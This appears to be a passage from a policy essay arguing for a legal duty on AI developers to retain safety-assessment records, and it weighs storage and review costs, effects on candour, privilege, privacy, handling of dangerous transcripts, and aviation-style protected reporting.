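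The total is about 7.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly $23 per terabyte a month at list prices, so three copies would cost about $6,100 a year, or $61,000 over ten years. Storage would still be affordable if the real cost were ten times higher. Even the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would be affordable to keep. If they average 100,000 tokens each, they take up about 190 terabytes, and three copies would cost about $1.6 million over ten years.

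Suppose the developer that tested whether its model would help someone make a dangerous virus published a report saying that the model gave useful help in 3% of 400 conversations. Two years later, an inspector opens the score sheet and finds 12 conversations marked as useful, which matches the report. But in the memo, which the company could have deleted under California's law, the biologist argued that the right number was 31, or almost 8%. The inspector can read the 19 disputed transcripts, or ask another biologist to, and then look at how the manager answered the memo before approving the release.

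The inspector might well side with the manager, perhaps because the 19 answers contained only textbook material. The file makes it possible to check, which protects a manager who made a reasonable decision and exposes one who brushed the memo aside. With only the published report, the inspector would know the 3% figure but nothing about the dispute.

### Whether people would stop writing things down

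The most serious objection is that staff will write less down if they know it will be kept for ten years. General Motors shows how this can happen. The company was already under the carmakers' retention rule when its engineers spent years failing to deal with an ignition switch that could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. A 2008 training presentation advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The fines on stockbrokers are similar evidence, since the messages the SEC wanted had moved to private phones.

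The US Federal Reserve provides better evidence, because researchers could compare what its officials said in meetings before and after a change. In 1993, members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that the Fed had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and they soon agreed to publish them after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that inexperienced members conformed more but also prepared more thoroughly, and judged that the effect on preparation was stronger.

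A retention duty would probably make staff somewhat less candid, and a rule that tried to capture every chat would make this worse. But people who want to avoid leaving evidence already avoid writing things down, as Google's employees did, without any special retention duty. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping line's routine safety reviews from disclosure, reasoning that companies have plenty of reasons to carry them out even if opponents can read the results.

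The design of the duty can also reduce the damage from people writing more guardedly. Transcripts and scores come from software, whose output does not change because someone will read it. The decision record is compulsory, so leaving it blank is a violation. Informal objections, such as an engineer asking a colleague "are we sure about this?", are most at risk, and no retention rule can force anyone to send them.

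### Lawyers, users and dangerous answers

Companies will object that a duty to keep candid assessments makes them prepare the other side's lawsuit and mixes legal advice with evidence. Privilege already protects the advice but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so an opponent can still obtain test results even if a lawyer has seen them. The developer could keep legal advice in a separate folder with a list of its contents. A court could then review any document whose label looked doubtful, such as an engineer's safety memo copied to a lawyer.

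Inspection is a harder problem because, in most American courts, a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege, and an AI law would need the same provision. Without it, a careful legal department would have good reason to keep the most revealing discussions out of the assessment file.

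Privacy matters most if the file includes real users' conversations. A broad duty can affect many uninvolved people, as did the order that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations. In Europe, people can often demand that a company erase their data. There is an exception for records that European law requires, but an American statute would not qualify. The simplest solution is to leave ordinary conversations out. To document real-world use, the file could contain counts and the few conversations that the company itself relied on as evidence, with personal details removed. The drawback is that a reviewer could not search users' conversations for a problem the company had overlooked.

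Dangerous content calls for more caution. A collection of a model's best answers about making a pathogen would be worth stealing, and a developer could reasonably say that it is safest to delete the answers once biologists have scored them. Deletion protects less while the company still has the model, because anyone who stole the model and removed its safeguards could generate the answers again. But it would still reduce the risk of theft by employees with access to the test results, since most of them have no access to the model.

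For that small class of transcripts, the developer could encrypt the file and give half the key to an outside custodian, so that neither could open it alone. Inspectors with security clearance would read it on the premises. If keeping the file still seemed too risky, a second expert could check the scores before deletion and sign a record of what the company destroyed and why. That would be weaker evidence than the transcripts, but much stronger than a percentage alone.

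Commercial secrets are easier to handle. Anthropic's redactions kept information from competitors, and a retention duty would not have required the company to publish it. Cotra would object that private inspection still leaves outside scientists relying on somebody else's judgment, and retention alone would not fix that. But it would preserve the evidence so that it could be published later, and material too sensitive to release in 2026 may be harmless by 2030.

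### Cost and small developers

Storage is cheap, so the main expense would be paying lawyers to review the documents. *Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012), a RAND Corporation study of large companies' lawsuits, found that lawyers' review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic evidence, which totaled around $18,000 for each gigabyte reviewed. At that rate, the 15 gigabytes of drafts and messages in the example would cost $270,000, more than four times as much as storing the whole file for ten years. AI tools have probably made review much cheaper since then. The company would face this expense only if someone sued or demanded the documents, though keeping more of them gives an opponent more reason to do either.

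The cost of engineers' time is harder to estimate. Somebody has to build the logging system, decide what is relevant and answer objections. A developer that runs millions of automated tests must record most of this to do its own work, so the extra effort is mainly in keeping the decision record and the discussion. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, this would be a minor expense.

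The burden of a retention duty would not be minor for a start-up with twelve employees. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008, following the Enron reforms. Record-keeping was only one of the new requirements, so the figure does not isolate the burden of a retention rule. The study also found that the firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed, which suggests the reforms raised the average quality of auditors as well as reducing their number.

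A computing threshold would exempt most small companies from the full duty. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, costs more than nearly any start-up has. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a model below a fixed threshold could in time be as dangerous as the ones the law now covers. A developer below the threshold could keep a much shorter file with the model's identity, its test results and a signed decision, which would require only a shared folder and an afternoon's work.

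### Protected reporting as a compromise

Aviation has a long-tested way of getting people to write down things that might embarrass them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

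The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the scheme since 1976. A pilot who files a report within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received well over a million reports and removes the names before sharing them.

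Airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, so pilots cannot choose whether to be recorded. In return, federal law bars the NTSB from releasing the recordings to the public and limits how the parties to a lawsuit can obtain and use them.

A rule for AI could combine the two by letting any employee who worked on an assessment file an objection with an independent custodian within ten days of the decision. The custodian would remove the employee's name, send the text to the company's directors and keep the original under seal. The employer could not punish the employee for objecting, and prosecutors could not use the objection against the employee unless he or she had falsified or destroyed evidence. Under California's law, by contrast, the company runs the anonymous channel itself.

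Deciding whether to protect the company too is difficult. Managers will discourage staff from filing objections if people suing the company can obtain every one, but if nobody can obtain them, an injured person loses the best evidence that the company was warned. It seems better to protect only the author, perhaps with a delay of a few years before civil opponents can read the objections, as with the Federal Reserve's transcripts. Regulators and criminal investigators should have access from the start.

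The scheme would work less well in an AI company than it does in aviation. Reports are voluntary, so a year without any could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to write. A report from one of the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States is also hard to trace. If only four people ran the biology tests, their manager could probably guess who wrote an objection even with the name removed.
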